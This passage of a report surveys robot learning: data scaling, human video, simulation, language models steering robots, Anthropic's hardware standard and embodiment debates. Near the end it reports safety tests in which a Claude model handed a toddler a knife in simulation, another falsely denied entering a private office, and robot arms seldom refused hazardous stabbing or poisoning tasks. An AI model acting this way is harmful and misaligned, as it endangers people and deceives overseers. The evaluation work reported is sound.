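The next model reduced the need for task-specific data further. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that watched one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then attempted the task without any more training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening jars and pulling money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task and ten small updates to the model, it reached 83%. These were short, simple tasks, and a robot that still fails about one attempt in six isn't reliable enough to work in a kitchen. But if a robot can learn a new task from five minutes of data, developers no longer need a large dataset for each one, and most of the cost moves into pretraining.

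### Video of people at work

Head-mounted cameras are cheaper still, and they leave the wearer's hands free. Ma and colleagues estimated that all public robot datasets together hold about 20,000 hours, while a single public release of first-person video from factories holds 100,000. But video contains no robot commands, so software has to track the wearer's hands in three dimensions and work out what a gripper would have done in their place. The software makes errors, and a gripper can't do everything a hand can.

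Even so, video may be the better material for pretraining. Ma and colleagues pretrained one version of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on 1,500 robot recordings of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the two versions predicted the robot's actions about equally well, with errors of 0.0067 for video and 0.0071 for robot data. On 25 other tasks, the errors were 0.0204 for video and 0.0254 for robot data. Adding more robot data had not reduced the error on these tasks, while adding more video had steadily reduced it. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the video, since robot data tends to come from a limited number of laboratory setups.

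A hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, compared with 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data, because teleoperated arms move slowly and often sit idle. This is a real advantage of video for a lab that pays by the hour, but it does not show whether one human example is as good as one robot example. The trials on physical robots also did not compare video pretraining with robot pretraining. They compared the video model with one that had neither kind of pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, the video model succeeded 90% of the time and the other model never did.

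*Learning from Failure* (2026) did make that comparison using task success. Its system succeeded 85.3% of the time after pretraining on human video and 61.3% after pretraining on an equal amount of data from DROID.

A model may still need robot data to be able to learn from people. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) added human video to the last stage of training an existing robot model. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by color. Adding the video roughly doubled performance on four tasks of this kind. The benefit was smaller for models that had seen less varied robot data.

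*UniWAM* (2026) found a similar threshold when it mixed human and robot data in pretraining. Human video made results worse in small datasets and began to help at about 1,000 hours. A model may need a lot of training data before it can relate a human hand to a gripper.

How developers label the video also matters. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and added human video labeled with hand positions. Average success on three real tasks rose from 55% with no video to 58% with 1,000 hours and 75% with 3,000, then fell to 55% with 5,000. Most of the fall came from a task with a cup, where success dropped from 100% to 40%, though with 20 trials per task, chance could account for part of that drop. When a neural network instead inferred the labels from changes between video frames, without tracking hands, success rose with each increase in video and reached 85%.

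Another approach is to edit the human videos so that they look more like robot data. *HuRo* (2026) did this and raised the average completion score on real robots from 51.5% to 80.3%. The gains were largest in unfamiliar conditions. Longer training can't explain them, because the number of training steps stayed the same.

The startup Dyna Robotics ran the largest experiment so far, pretraining its Dyna-2 model on up to a million hours of human video and no robot data. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reported that, after some further training on robots, the average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

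### Simulation and world models

Most humanoid makers already use simulation to teach their robots to walk. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the startup Skild trained a controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and a four-legged robot using it could keep going even when engineers sawed its legs in half.

Handling objects is harder to learn by trial and error, because a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed and so has nothing to reinforce. In a 2017 experiment described by Understanding AI, a simulated robot hand took 50 hours to learn to hammer a nail, even with extra rewards for partial progress. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and learned a better technique. Simulation can therefore get more out of human data, but it doesn't easily replace it.

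Small errors in simulated contact also matter. Goldberg noted that an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Topic Queue summarized a test called GAUGE, which compared three physics engines with measurements of real motion on 14 types of task. None was accurate on all of them, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids, which are common in kitchens and laundry rooms.

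Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome these errors by varying their simulations, much as OpenAI had done with its robot hand. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated recordings in 94,200 different environments. The resulting model could control a real robot in several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. They did not attempt tasks with cloth, rope or food, or fitting one part tightly into another, which they described as open problems.

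World models can learn from video that has no action labels. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) kept its robot data fixed and gradually increased its world model's human video to 53,000 hours. Scores on unseen tasks kept rising and reached 72.4. Dyna-2 and the model Ma and colleagues tested use a related method, learning to predict upcoming video frames and actions together.

The predictions aren't yet reliable enough to replace experience. The video generators in the GAUGE test produced motions of roughly the right form but got the accelerations and momentum transfer wrong. Test scores can also mislead. Topic Queue described a world model that scored 84% on a planning test under one set of published instructions and 14% under another.

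### What would a scaling law have to show?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Such laws helped language labs justify spending large sums, because they could estimate in advance how much a bigger model would improve. Generalist fitted the same kind of formula to robots:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next action after the model has trained on a task, D is the number of trajectories in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth.

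Other groups use a log-linear law, L = a − b ln D, in which every tenfold increase in data (D) reduces the error (L) by the same amount. *EgoScale* (2026) found this pattern between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, and *IronMind* (2026) between 250 and 10,000 hours for a humanoid. A log-linear law cannot hold indefinitely, because with enough data the predicted error would fall below zero.

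The table shows how much the larger datasets helped in several of these experiments.

| Experiment | Data varied | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Robot pretraining data | 300 to 30,000 | Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1% to 44.1% |
| Dyna-2, reported by Topic Queue | Human video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Average score rose from 20% to 53% |
| Ma and colleagues | Human video | 100 to 5,000 | Error on unseen tasks fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 |
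| *IronMind* | First-person data | 250 to 10,000 | Error in finger opening fell from 20.0 to 15.7 mm |
| *LAPT-Scale*, learned labels | Human video | 0 to 5,000 | Success rose from 55% to 85% |

In the two experiments with the widest ranges, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 to 14 percentage points. Dyna Robotics wants to reach 10 million hours. If its average kept rising at the same rate with each tenfold increase, that would bring it to about 64%. Reaching 97% would take 10 billion hours, over ten times Goldberg's total. At an assumed $10 per hour of video, going from 1 million to 10 million hours would cost $90 million, while going from 1 billion to 10 billion would cost $90 billion. Language labs faced less of this problem because most of their text already existed.

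Extrapolating from an average is risky, though, because individual tasks can improve suddenly. Dyna-2 never turned the key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but it succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million hours. GEN-1 reached 99% on its simple tasks with half a million hours by combining pretraining with other methods. A lab that wants robots for a few valuable jobs may not need as much data as the average trend suggests.

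To invest in robotics as confidently as it does in language, a lab would need a scaling law that predicts success on real robots in unfamiliar places. Most published laws predict errors on recorded actions. *EgoScale* and *UniWAM* both found that these errors track real performance, but *LAPT-Scale* showed that more hours of data can also make a robot worse. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) came closer to what a lab would need by measuring task success directly, and it found that variety improves results separately from hours. The most convincing evidence would be an accurate forecast that a lab published before training a much larger model.

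The law would also have to cover reliability. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguished breadth (how many situations a robot can cope with) from depth (how precisely and reliably it performs a skill). Most research on scaling has measured breadth. A robot that can attempt a thousand household tasks but fails at each one time in ten would still often cause damage.

### Can robots learn touch from video?

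Rodney Brooks, who cofounded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, wrote that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data" (quoted in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). People rely on dense touch sensors in their fingertips and on a sense of force and position throughout the body, and video records neither. Brooks's 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however many billions investors spend training them.

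He also argued that speech recognition, image labeling and language models succeeded because engineers had first found good ways to structure the data for each field. In his view, companies that hope to teach robots dexterity from videos are skipping that work for touch. If he is right, the 100,000-year gap hardly matters, because even a billion hours of video would lack the information that robots need most.

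Robots have since done things that are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. Turning a key requires contact and some feel for resistance, and Dyna-2 learned to do it mainly by training on more video. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model to perform a series of very difficult manipulation tasks.

Teleoperation also suggests that vision is enough for many tasks. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, so the tasks they complete this way can be done largely by sight. A camera can show a sponge compressing or a glass starting to slip. Recordings of people may also contain some indirect information about touch, since people adjust their movements to what they feel.

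Brooks's argument is stronger for jobs that depend on controlling force. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, judged that long, dynamic tasks of this kind, such as changing a light switch, remain well beyond what VLAs can do reliably. An operator working by sight would also struggle with many of these jobs, so neither teleoperation nor video provides many good examples to copy. The obvious remedy is to add touch sensors to the recording devices and the robots, and Topic Queue noted the release of N₀, a model that uses touch. But existing human video has no touch data, so developers who need it will have to collect new data, starting from a much smaller base.

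### Putting robots to work first

Goldberg wants companies to put robots into paid work before they are general-purpose, and to collect data from them there. He accepts that models trained end to end on enough data will eventually work best, but he doubts that investors and the public will wait that long. Until then, he wants companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers split a job into parts, such as tracking an object, planning a path around obstacles and calculating the joint angles, and can test or replace each part separately. This can make a robot reliable enough to sell years before a purely learned system would be.

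Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages in this way, with people stepping in when the robots drop one, which happens a few times an hour. The company later used the data to help its robots learn to stack packages, a rather different skill. Goldberg also cited Waymo, whose driverless cars collect data on every trip. Both examples support his argument, although he has a stake in Ambi.

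Data from working robots also helps models that rely mainly on learning. Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave, a company that ships robots to customers, to its pretraining data. Weave's robots then missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many human interventions. At another company, Ultra, a robot running a Physical Intelligence model packed customer orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy.

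A robot must already be useful before anyone will let it collect data on the job, which Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, called a "chicken-and-egg problem" in his interview with Understanding AI. Goldberg's method solves this for jobs that engineers can simplify, but those jobs also tend to produce the most repetitive data. Stacking packages is a small step for a robot that already sorts them, but nobody has shown that a series of such steps leads to a robot that can clear a stranger's table.

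Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, expects working robots to start improving themselves much sooner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run a household entirely on their own. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he did not expect humanoids to fulfill such hopes within ten years. Both want robots to learn on the job, but Levine thinks learned models are nearly good enough to deploy.

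## How far do better language models improve robots without robot training?

Better language models have made robots much easier to program and direct, even when the models' developers did no robotics work. The models still handle objects clumsily, react too slowly to keep a robot balanced, and lose track of the robot's location. A lab that expects general progress to fix these problems has little reason to pay for its own robotics program. Anthropic has tested how much this progress helps with robotics across several generations of Claude, and since September 2026 outside groups have published stronger results with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

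### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the organizers split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Both teams first drove the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own laptops to it, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and write a program to steer it. Last, they had to program the dog to find and fetch the ball by itself.

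The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. The team without Claude believed some incorrect advice online, discarded the easiest of several connection methods and eventually needed a hint from the organizers. But once it had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, which produced about nine times as much code and sometimes got distracted by it. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball on its own.

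There was only one team on each side, so the difference may be due as much to the people as to Claude. All eight people also used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed the team without it more than it would slow most people.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Opus 4.7 could do most of them without human help. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Opus 4.7 also needed about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Both teams were beginners, and an experienced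 roboticist would probably have been much faster.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control. People using the handheld controller had succeeded because they could see the ball roll off course and adjust the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware was capable of the task.

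Ilie and colleagues credited this progress to general scaling rather than a "concerted effort" to improve Claude at robotics. That is easy to believe for these tasks, because finding the right driver, reading a sensor and writing a ball detector are ordinary software work, and none of the tasks required Claude to control the dog's legs.

### Four ways to control a robot

The following month, Berman and colleagues published tests that did include the legs. They gave twelve models from five companies control of simulated robots, from a simple pendulum to an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They compared four kinds of control:

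- The model chooses each command itself, such as the turning force at a joint or the next small movement of a gripper.
- The model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands, and the program then runs the robot.
- The model designs a reward and trains a small neural network by reinforcement learning, and the network runs the robot.
- The model directs a robot policy that somebody else has already trained.

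The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a normalized average over many robots and tasks, so 0.389 doesn't mean a 39% success rate. The average also doesn't show how much performance depended on the kind of control. The same model could do well when it wrote a program but very poorly when it had to set the joints itself.

Python programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But these skills were fragile, and when the starting positions included some with the robot on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

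Writing a Python program also gets around the models' slowness, because the model does its reasoning before the program runs. To balance a legged robot command by command, the models would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. Giving Opus 4.6 and 4.7 a high reasoning budget barely changed most results, and they typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so delays matter less. Berman and colleagues tested models on a set of 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model had 200 attempts and controlled the gripper one command at a time. Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 11 attempts (5.5%), while several models never succeeded. But newer models got further before failing, and Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach and grasp the right object.

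The researchers gave the model a simple tool, a small red X drawn on the view from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and receive a description of what was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, or from 3 attempts in 50 to 16. A depth map, which shows distances across the whole image as colors, made almost no difference. The model could apparently use a distance given as a number but couldn't reliably get it from a picture. Similarly, steering the four-legged robot became easier for every model that received a compass heading in degrees. Neither tool requires robot data, so engineers can get more out of a general model than its unaided score suggests.

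Language models also struggled with navigation, even when a pretrained policy moved the legs and they only had to steer. In one test, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out the whole route in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever reached the end, even after twenty. With a real robot dog, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. Some turned too late or wrongly judged that they had entered a corridor. In another real-world test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot.

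### Why supervising a robot policy can make it worse

Berman and colleagues also paired the models with a VLA, MolmoAct, on the 40 kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, which the language model could accept, edit or replace. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but still worse than MolmoAct alone.

A little algebra shows how a supervisor can do harm. Let p be the VLA's success rate when it works alone. Suppose the supervisor spoils a share h of the attempts that would have succeeded, and rescues a share r of those that would have failed. The success rate of the pair is then

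S = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

so supervision helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than ph. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor spoils one good attempt in ten, it has to rescue nine out of ten bad ones just to break even. Language models that rarely complete these tasks on their own are unlikely to manage that. Mythos Preview, the best of them at direct control, did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced good movements too often.

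The researchers also made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, so p was zero and the supervisor could not lower the success rate. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. Opus 4 and 4.1 forwarded MolmoAct's movements about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they could not tell when it was failing. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

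A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would face both situations, often within minutes. The useful skill is judging when not to intervene in the policy, and newer Claude models do this better than older ones. The drop in performance on familiar tasks may also be smaller in systems where the language model only chooses the next step, because it has fewer chances to interfere.

### Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra

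None of the models in Anthropic's July tests came close to a good VLA at controlling a robot directly. But in September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 robot policies with public results on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Across 2,100 attempts, Astra received three camera views and the positions of two robot arms, and chose where each gripper should go next. Conventional software, with no learned policy, worked out the joint movements.

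The table compares its success rates with those of the two highest-ranked policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA (G0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra's lead came from tasks where the hard part is working out what to do. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no policy succeeded in more than 5%. But in a mahjong task, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task, which the best policy did in 90% of attempts. It also knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block and missed an object on a moving conveyor.

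The comparison slightly favored Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring, which the policies had not received. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash got the same help and succeeded only 0.88% and 1.92% of the time, respectively. So the ability arrived suddenly, and other capable language models don't necessarily have it. A lab that waits for general progress may get a large improvement in robotics without working on it, but it can't count on getting one from its next model.

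It is also unclear whether Astra had no robot training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents it as a model for computer use, software, science and professional work. But OpenAI has a large lab that records robot data, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether Astra was trained on any of those recordings. Zhang and colleagues ruled out only extra training for their own tests. Claude's smaller gains are therefore better evidence of what general training alone can do.

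Other groups also found that a model can understand a task but fail to carry it out. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested Astra in more than 2,000 trials with their own control software. It succeeded 26.9% of the time on RoboDojo and 76% on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. Astra completed only 11.1% of the tasks they designed to be easy to understand but require the gripper to turn and shift precisely at the same time. On real robots, it was reliable at tasks that only required picking things up and putting them down, but its overall success rate was 40%. It failed some tasks every time and sometimes chose unsafe grips.

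Rodney Brooks argues that robots need touch. When Zhou and colleagues gave Astra readings from touch sensors, it used them to correct its movements. A general model can apparently make some sense of touch without special training if the robot has the sensors.

*VICTR* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robot policies from a few examples, also tested Astra in place of its own policy. The paper judged Astra a capable planner but considered robot-specific policies still better at physical execution. Astra compared more favorably in Nvidia's simulated test, where a Codex agent running it beat specialized policies by more than 20 percentage points. The results differ partly because the benchmarks reward different skills and partly because each group connected the model to the robot differently.

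### What transfers and what doesn't

Of language models' skills, programming transfers best to robots. It accounts for most of the progress in Project Fetch and for the balancing programs, and it lets a model control a machine that moves faster than the model can respond. Planning and understanding instructions also transfer, as Astra's results on open-ended tasks show.

Models have also become better at recovering from errors, at least over short periods. Berman and colleagues found that on simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models mostly did no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved much more when they tried again. But on an arm task, most models relied mainly on the last few steps, since they did about as well when the researchers deleted most of the earlier history from their input.

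That may be enough for moving a plate, but a robot that travels has to remember where it has been. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested this with a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, divided the job into five parts and compared 15 models with software its staff had written with help from coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that software on four parts, including detecting and following the person. It fell far short on the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video. Errors in the 3D model then caused navigation errors on the real drone, which flew into a wall that Fable 5 had identified as a doorway.

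Better language models help least with precise contact and fast control. Project Fetch ended with a badly controlled push, and Astra's worst category on RoboDojo was precision. Further general training may well improve the movements a model chooses, as Astra's gain over GPT-5.5 suggests, but it does not make a large model fast enough to keep a robot balanced. Someone has to write a controller or train a policy to do that.

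So far, someone else has usually done the robot training. A pretrained policy moved the robot dog's legs in the navigation tests, and MolmoAct supplied the skill that Claude lacked with the arm. Anthropic can do without its own robot training as long as other companies and universities sell or publish good policies. If developers keep the best policies to themselves, a lab without its own could have an excellent planner but no good policy for it to direct.

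### The Model Hardware Standard

Current models are better suited to laboratories and factories than to homes, because lab and factory machines stay in known places and much of the work is choosing settings and coordinating steps. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard lets Claude and other models do this kind of physical work with existing equipment.

The standard centers on the driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Anthropic reduced the driver's commands to simple ones such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The device's owner adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in ordinary language or answering an AI agent's questions. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For a robot arm,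 these could include limits on speed and angle, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

An agent can send commands one at a time or write a script that chains them together. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this to learn how the adjustment worked. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. The script ran without Claude reasoning at every step, so the model's slowness no longer mattered.

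Early users have reported good results:

- QuEra, a quantum computing company, had an agent develop a controller that returns a laser to the exact frequency it needs. The controller succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help.
- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments on how cells or molecules respond to different doses about three times faster than before. An agent coordinated a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces.
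- At the Janelia Research Campus, which helped develop the standard, a scientist used it to run a microscopy rig that had previously required seven separate vendor programs.

These are brief accounts from selected partners. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much came simply from automating the work, which a good programmer could also have done, though more slowly.

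The standard only works with devices that have a programming interface. Forlini reported that Anthropic was helping manufacturers add connections to existing products and build new ones that support the standard. Claude's limited understanding of physical events is a more basic problem. When protein samples foamed at the biotech company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the resulting errors had a physical cause and were not a software bug. The standard also makes a robot arm easier to command, but it doesn't make Claude better at gripping unfamiliar objects.

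The standard gives Anthropic a cheap way into physical work because partners supply the equipment and expertise, so the company needs no robots, factories or teleoperators of its own. Anthropic gets no exclusive advantage, since the standard also works with competitors' models, but wider use would still increase demand for Claude.

### Why Anthropic tests robots it doesn't build

Anthropic expects AI to become able to do many things people do, including operating robots, and wants to measure how close that is. Anthropic and Andon Labs described such measurements as a key reason the Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that ran the robot tests, exists. They chose a drone because the skills used to operate one could help a search-and-rescue team or someone who wants to spy on people.

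Testing the parts of a task separately can give early warning that models may soon complete the whole task. Fable 5 couldn't yet fly the whole drone mission, but it could do all but one part, so a later model's success could seem sudden. In the tests, models also reached a given level in their best run about six months before they reached it on average.

In 2025, Anthropic linked robot skills to AI that can develop better AI by itself, an ability treated as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argued that if its models approached this threshold, their skill with robots and other hardware might improve abruptly and would need monitoring. It added that controlling existing hardware is much easier than designing and building new machines, and that physical trial and error might slow progress.

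Berman and colleagues concluded that safety tests of a model alone underestimate what it could do. A model that fails to move a robot's joints may look harmless, but anyone who deploys it would probably give it a trained policy to direct.

Testing a model only in writing can also overestimate how well it will behave when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then as tasks for a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always acted safely and honestly. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke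 failures, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would do such things in ordinary use.

Models also seldom refuse dangerous orders when they control physical robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which the group Robocurve gave five hazardous tasks to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot policy MolmoAct2. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.

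Anthropic has given no comparable explanation for not training robot models, but its economic research suggests a possible one. *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can already do three-quarters of physical work tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. That finding would give Anthropic a reason not to hurry into building robots. It still has to make its models safe to use with them, because customers can connect Claude to a robot arm even if Anthropic never builds one.

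## Does general intelligence need a body?

General intelligence probably doesn't need a body for reasoning, science or office work, since AI systems without bodies already do much of all three. Skilled physical work does seem to require some experience of how things move and respond, though much of that experience may come from video or simulation instead of a robot.

People who say that AI needs a body may mean that words have no meaning for a system that has never sensed anything. They may mean that a learner can't become generally capable without physical experience. Or they may only mean that they won't call a machine AGI if it can't do physical work. These claims are independent. For example, someone could believe that a chatbot understands every word it produces but not call it AGI because it can't do physical tasks such as cooking.

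### Can words mean anything without senses?

A person who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition is just more Chinese characters. A program could likewise follow the dictionary perfectly without understanding what a horse is. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the dictionary example in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines this as the question of how an AI system's representations and outputs could mean something in themselves, without a person to interpret them.

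Harnad thought the problem was solvable. His solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes, begins with the senses:

1. The senses produce an analog copy of whatever is in front of them, which lets the system tell one input from another.
2. The system reduces these copies to the features that distinguish a category, such as horses.
3. The names of such categories become a basic set of symbols.
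4. All other symbols come from combining the basic ones. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

Only the basic set needs the senses, and none of these steps requires arms or legs. A neural network with a camera could do the sensing. Harnad was also writing about symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he expected neural networks to be part of the remedy. Whether his problem applies to language models, which are neural networks, is therefore open to dispute. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to them because a model trained only on text has received only symbols.

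Rodney Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output don't count. Brooks also thought a robot hardly needs an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model" and the robot can look again. His robot Allen treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away from an obstacle. A second layer of control made Allen wander, and a third made it head for distant places.

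Brooks argued mainly from evolution. About three billion years passed between the first single cells and the first fish, but people have been writing for less than 5,000 years. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings. He also considered whether progress sped up because evolution had discovered symbols, which would let AI researchers start with symbols and skip movement and sensing, but he rejected this explanation because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

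AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Machines learned to write essays and prove theorems before they could reliably clear a table, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning has to be built on movement. A defender of Brooks could reply that language models depend on bodies indirectly, since they learned from text by people who had them. That is probably true, but it also means that a later system can learn to reason without first learning to move. Brooks has not given up the idea, and recently republished his 2011 paper on embodied intelligence in a post quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

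His narrower warning has held up better. He thought symbols developed without physical grounding would fit a robot's sensors and motors badly. Something like this happened when GPT-6 Astra identified the right mahjong tile but never completed the task.

### Chalmers and the pure thinker

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, tried to refute the grounding argument that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses and they have none.

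Chalmers mainly attacked the second premise. He imagined a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air who could not see anything or feel his own limbs but would still know that he existed. Chalmers's pure thinker could start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

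Chalmers then argued that if people can coherently imagine a pure thinker, one is possible unless something specific rules it out. He considered theories that might do so by tying thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or action. Each has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all of them. He found the weak versions plausible, since the concept "red", for example, may well depend on having seen red. But only a strong version would rule out a pure thinker, and he judged the evidence that the concept "two" depends on the senses to be poor.

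A pure thinker still could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and it would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could understand space mathematically but might lack the ordinary concept of space that comes from seeing and moving. Chalmers thought language would fill some of these gaps. A being that could only read and write could still think about Barack Obama, because the name reached it through a chain of people that began with Obama.

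The step from "imaginable" to "possible" is the weakest part of the argument. A skeptic can answer that people only seem to imagine thought without senses, and Chalmers admitted that somebody might discover a hidden link between thought and the senses. Even if pure thinkers are possible, it doesn't follow that training on text produces one, and Chalmers did not claim that language models think. But anyone who says that a text-trained model can't reason now needs a better explanation than its lack of senses. The premise that models lack senses is also less secure now that most frontier models accept images, though Chalmers left open whether that counts as sensing.

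### How much has a four-year-old seen?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs, makes a case about learning instead of meaning. He thinks that text doesn't contain enough information about the world to produce human-level intelligence. His best-known argument compares the training text of a language model with what a small child has seen:

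bytes seen = waking seconds × optic nerve fibers × bytes per fiber per second

In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) estimated that a child takes in about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes of visual data in the first four years, assuming 16,000 waking hours and 2 million optic nerve fibers that each carry 10 bytes per second. He put a language model's training data at 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, about a fiftieth as much. At that rate, a child takes in more data than the model in about 300 waking hours.

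In *World Models*, a later talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) assumed more text and a much lower data rate for the optic nerve than in his earlier figures.

| | March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | About 10^14 bytes |
| Bytes per nerve fiber per second | 10 | 1 |
| Total seen by age four | 1.1 × 10^15 bytes | About 10^14 bytes |
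| Child's data compared with the model's | About 50 times as much | About the same |

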